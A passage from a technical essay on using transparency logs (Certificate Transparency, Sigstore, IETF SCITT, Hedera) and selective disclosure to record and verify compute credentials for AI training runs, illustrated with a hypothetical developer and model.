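A salt hides a record's contents but not when the record was added to the ledger. On many ledgers, anyone can look up when DIDs and their keys changed. In Halpin's example, a patient's DID document gains a link to a COVID-19 testing centre. The change reveals that the patient had a test, roughly on which day, and probably in which area.

The pattern could reveal an AI developer's schedule. If Heron-1's run had 100,000 steps in 30 days and the developer published a commitment after each one, a new entry would appear about every 26 seconds. A six-hour gap would suggest a crash. When the entries stopped, competitors would know that the main run had ended and could start guessing the release date.

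Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use commitments like these in their zero-knowledge protocol. They say that outsiders could infer only the model's number of layers and approximate scale, which developers already have to disclose to regulators. Their list seems to leave out the arrival times.

The developer could instead publish one combined hash every hour, which would give 720 entries in 30 days whatever happened during the run. It could continue publishing meaningless entries after the run ended. However, it could still change each hour's records until it published that hour's hash.

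### Certificate Transparency

The oldest large system of transparency logs protects websites. A browser accepts a site's public key if one of many certificate authorities has signed it. A careless or dishonest authority could sign a false key for a bank's website, and the bank might never find out. Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible:

1. The authority sends each certificate to one or more public logs.
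2. Each log returns a signed promise to include it.
3. Major browsers reject certificates that arrive without enough of these promises.
4. The bank watches the logs for certificates that it never ordered.

The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the root and the number of entries. A short Merkle path proves that a certificate is in the log. Anyone who kept an earlier root can also ask for a consistency proof, a few hashes showing that the new tree contains all the old entries in the same order.

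A dishonest operator could show one tree to the bank and another to everybody else. But each side would hold a signed root inconsistent with the other's, and comparing them would expose the operator. Some logs use "witnesses", outside organisations that check each root for consistency and sign it, so that detection doesn't depend on the two sides happening to compare roots.

Certificate Transparency is changing to a cheaper design that stores the log as static files. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, planned to stop writing to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down three months later (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Its production logs are now Sycamore and Willow, which both use the new design (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*). Writing for Google's Chrome team in *Discussion*, DeBlasio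 (2025) said the team was by then increasingly comfortable with dropping its requirement for one older-style log. The first log of the new type costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to the newsletter Feisty Duck, so a regulator could afford to run one.

Keeping a log of compute credentials online for long enough might be difficult. Logs of website certificates can close after a few years because the certificates expire, but a log of compute credentials would have to stay online much longer. In May 2026 the certificate company DigiCert gave about nine days' notice that it would switch off some old logs (Roos, 2026, *DigiCert*). One reader asked the company to save those that a public archive hadn't already copied.

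### Sigstore

Sigstore applies the same idea to software. When a programmer signs a file, the signature goes into a public log called Rekor. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes signing claims about training through Sigstore, without a blockchain. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers put hashes of their training data into a transparency log before training begins. This would stop a developer from rewriting the data's history afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the training run used that data.

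Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that costs less to run. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why one of the company's software projects adopted it. NVIDIA wants to find any signature made under the project's identity that didn't come from a genuine release, which would suggest someone had compromised the signing process. On the old log, its search ran about 50 times more slowly than the log grew. The new design lets software read entries in bulk, so one computer can keep up.

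Larkfield could watch a log in the same way for credentials it never signed. A thief with Larkfield's key would avoid the log if possible, so verifiers would also have to reject any credential without proof that it was logged.

The new version of Rekor includes witnesses but doesn't date its entries, so a signer needs a timestamp from a separate authority. The authority signs the file's hash together with the time. A verifier of a compute credential would rely on Rekor for proof that the credential was logged and on the authority for its date. Using two or three authorities would make the date harder to falsify.

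The redesign is running, but Sigstore has decided to keep the old version as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. The new version requires changes to signing software, as will the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

According to Sigstore's documentation, the public service has an availability target of 99.5%, which allows about 44 hours offline a year. An outage would delay new entries more than it would disrupt checks, because the proof of inclusion can be distributed with the signed file. The log's openness makes monitoring possible, but it also makes patterns easy to study. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, October 2025) offered a copy of the entire public log as a searchable database.

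### The IETF's general standard

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard that extends this approach to almost any signed statement about a product. The project's name is Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, or SCITT. Its architecture, published by the RFC Editor as RFC 9943, treats Certificate Transparency as a special case. For Heron-1 it would work like this:

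1. Larkfield signs a statement that contains the credential or, to keep it confidential, a salted hash of it.
2. A transparency service checks Larkfield's signature and applies its own admission rules, which it has to publish in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion.
4. The developer presents the credential, statement and receipt. The regulator can check the receipt without contacting the service.

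Larkfield could register the same statement with one service in Europe and another in the United States. A regulator could then rely on whichever it trusted, and no single service would control the record. This addresses much of the defenders' argument for a blockchain.

SCITT statements must use COSE, an existing IETF format for signed messages, but their content can be in any format, including a W3C credential. The service doesn't have to be able to parse the content, and registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. RFC 9943 tells verifiers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. Verifiers that follow this rule would reject unlogged credentials, but a developer could still run an undeclared cluster without issuing a statement about it.

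The log's order can also mislead readers, since Larkfield might sign one statement in March and another in April, but register the April one first. A service that loses control of its signing key may roll the log back to a point before the theft. Genuine entries made after that point would need new receipts, so issuers should keep copies of everything they submit.

The surrounding standards are unfinished. In November 2026, the IETF project's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed the specification for communicating with a service in final editing and one receipt format due for consideration on 17 December. It also listed 39 related drafts, including many about AI agents and one about anchoring timestamps to Bitcoin.

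*Applying SCITT to Hardware, IoT Device, and Cloud Compute Resource Supply Chains* (Aoki, 2026) is the draft closest to compute credentials. It describes how a cloud company, a tenant and an auditor could each register statements about a computing job, including which GPUs the tenant received. A verifier would then check whether the statements were recent and consistent. The draft has no fields for FLOP, and Aoki warns that a valid receipt doesn't make a claim about hardware true. The draft is one person's proposal and expires on 8 January 2027.

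### EQTY Lab and Hedera

EQTY Lab's notary collects signed statements from protected processors into a manifest and anchors it on the Hedera ledger (Hedera, 2024). A council of large companies, including Dell, backs the network, so verifiers still rely to some extent on known organisations.

Hedera gives a good reason for the timestamp. Suppose Larkfield's processors attest the Heron-1 run in March, and in September researchers publish a way to forge such attestations. Anybody could then forge an attestation dated March, but they couldn't give it a ledger entry from March. The original's ledger entry would therefore let the regulator keep some confidence in it, unless somebody had already discovered the flaw by March and kept it secret.

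Hedera also says that the timestamp lets verifiers trust attestations made after a repair, but the timestamp alone can't establish this. If Larkfield repaired its processors in October, a manifest anchored in November could still contain an attestation from September. The regulator would need the attestation itself to identify the repaired software and include a fresh random number generated after the repair.

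EQTY Lab would lose little for this purpose by using a transparency log with witnesses and independent timestamps instead of Hedera. It would give up smart contracts, programs that run on the ledger and that Hedera promotes as a way to coordinate AI work. A regulator checking a past run doesn't need those or the 10,000 transactions a second that Hedera advertises, because a manifest every hour would be enough.

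The more practical loss for EQTY Lab would be its existing integration with a ledger whose operators it doesn't control. It would have to build a new integration, and if it ran the log itself, witnesses would become essential. The product's launch date is unclear. In December 2024 Hedera expected it to launch in early 2025, but Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) describes it as launched in one place and gives the launch year as 2026 in another.

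### The ledger in the zero-knowledge protocol

In the protocol by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer posts its commitments to a public ledger before and during training. The auditor can check steps during the run or afterwards. Before each round of checks, the auditor signs the latest entry, which locks everything posted up to that point, and only then reveals which steps it will check. If the developer could change its commitments after learning which steps were chosen, it could falsify every step and repair only those.

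To prevent this, the auditor needs to get a copy of the commitments before it reveals its choices, and it could keep that copy on its own computer. Other people need a shared record mainly in case the auditor and developer later rewrite the history together. A transparency log with outside witnesses would serve both purposes, so the protocol would lose almost nothing by using one.

A model with 100 layers would produce 600 Merkle roots at each training step, or 60 million over 100,000 steps. At 32 bytes each, they would take up 1.9 gigabytes, an awkward amount to put on a public blockchain. The developer could instead keep the roots and publish one hash covering each step's roots, which might cost less and would reduce the public record to 3.2 megabytes.

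Two rival governments might not accept the same log operator. Each could run its own log and require the developer to register with both, so that changing the record would take both governments' cooperation. A public blockchain would help mainly if one government expected the other to refuse or delay entries, although a refusal would be obvious and might break the treaty.

### Revealing part of a credential

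Larkfield's full credential for Heron-1 would contain trade secrets, such as how the developer divided its compute between the main run and synthetic data. Selective disclosure lets the developer show some fields and hide the rest without spoiling the signature. One simple version uses salts again:

1. Larkfield gives each field its own random salt and hashes the salt, the field's name and its value together.
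2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the developer the fields and salts.
3. The developer sends a customer the signed list, along with the values and salts of the fields it wants to reveal.
4. The customer hashes each revealed field and checks that the result is on the list. The other hashes reveal nothing about their contents.

A company that wants to modify Heron-1 might receive the weights hash and the total compute, while the regulator receives everything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly let the developer commit to a set of claims, such as a FLOP limit, and open them at the start or on request, while the model's specification stays private.

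The developer has to choose the fields carefully. If a customer sees a total of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and a main run of 8.3 × 10^24, they can subtract to find that the synthetic data took roughly 2 × 10^24. A customer who only needs to know whether the total is below 10^25 could receive a separate yes-or-no field, but Larkfield would have to add it before signing. A zero-knowledge proof could show whether the total is below any chosen threshold without revealing the total, but it would require more complicated software.

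Two customers who compared their copies would see the same list of hashes and know that they had the same credential. This is a serious flaw in a health certificate, because shops and employers could combine their records to follow a patient. The unfinished BBS signature scheme is meant to prevent such matching. Matching matters much less for a model, because its customers usually know its name already, so compute credentials could use the simpler list of hashes.

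Selective disclosure also lets a dishonest developer hide an awkward figure while appearing legitimate. A regulator should therefore publish a list of fields that developers must reveal to it, and treat any missing field as a failed check. The regulator would then hold the salts and secrets of every large developer it supervised, and would have to protect them at least as well as the developers do.
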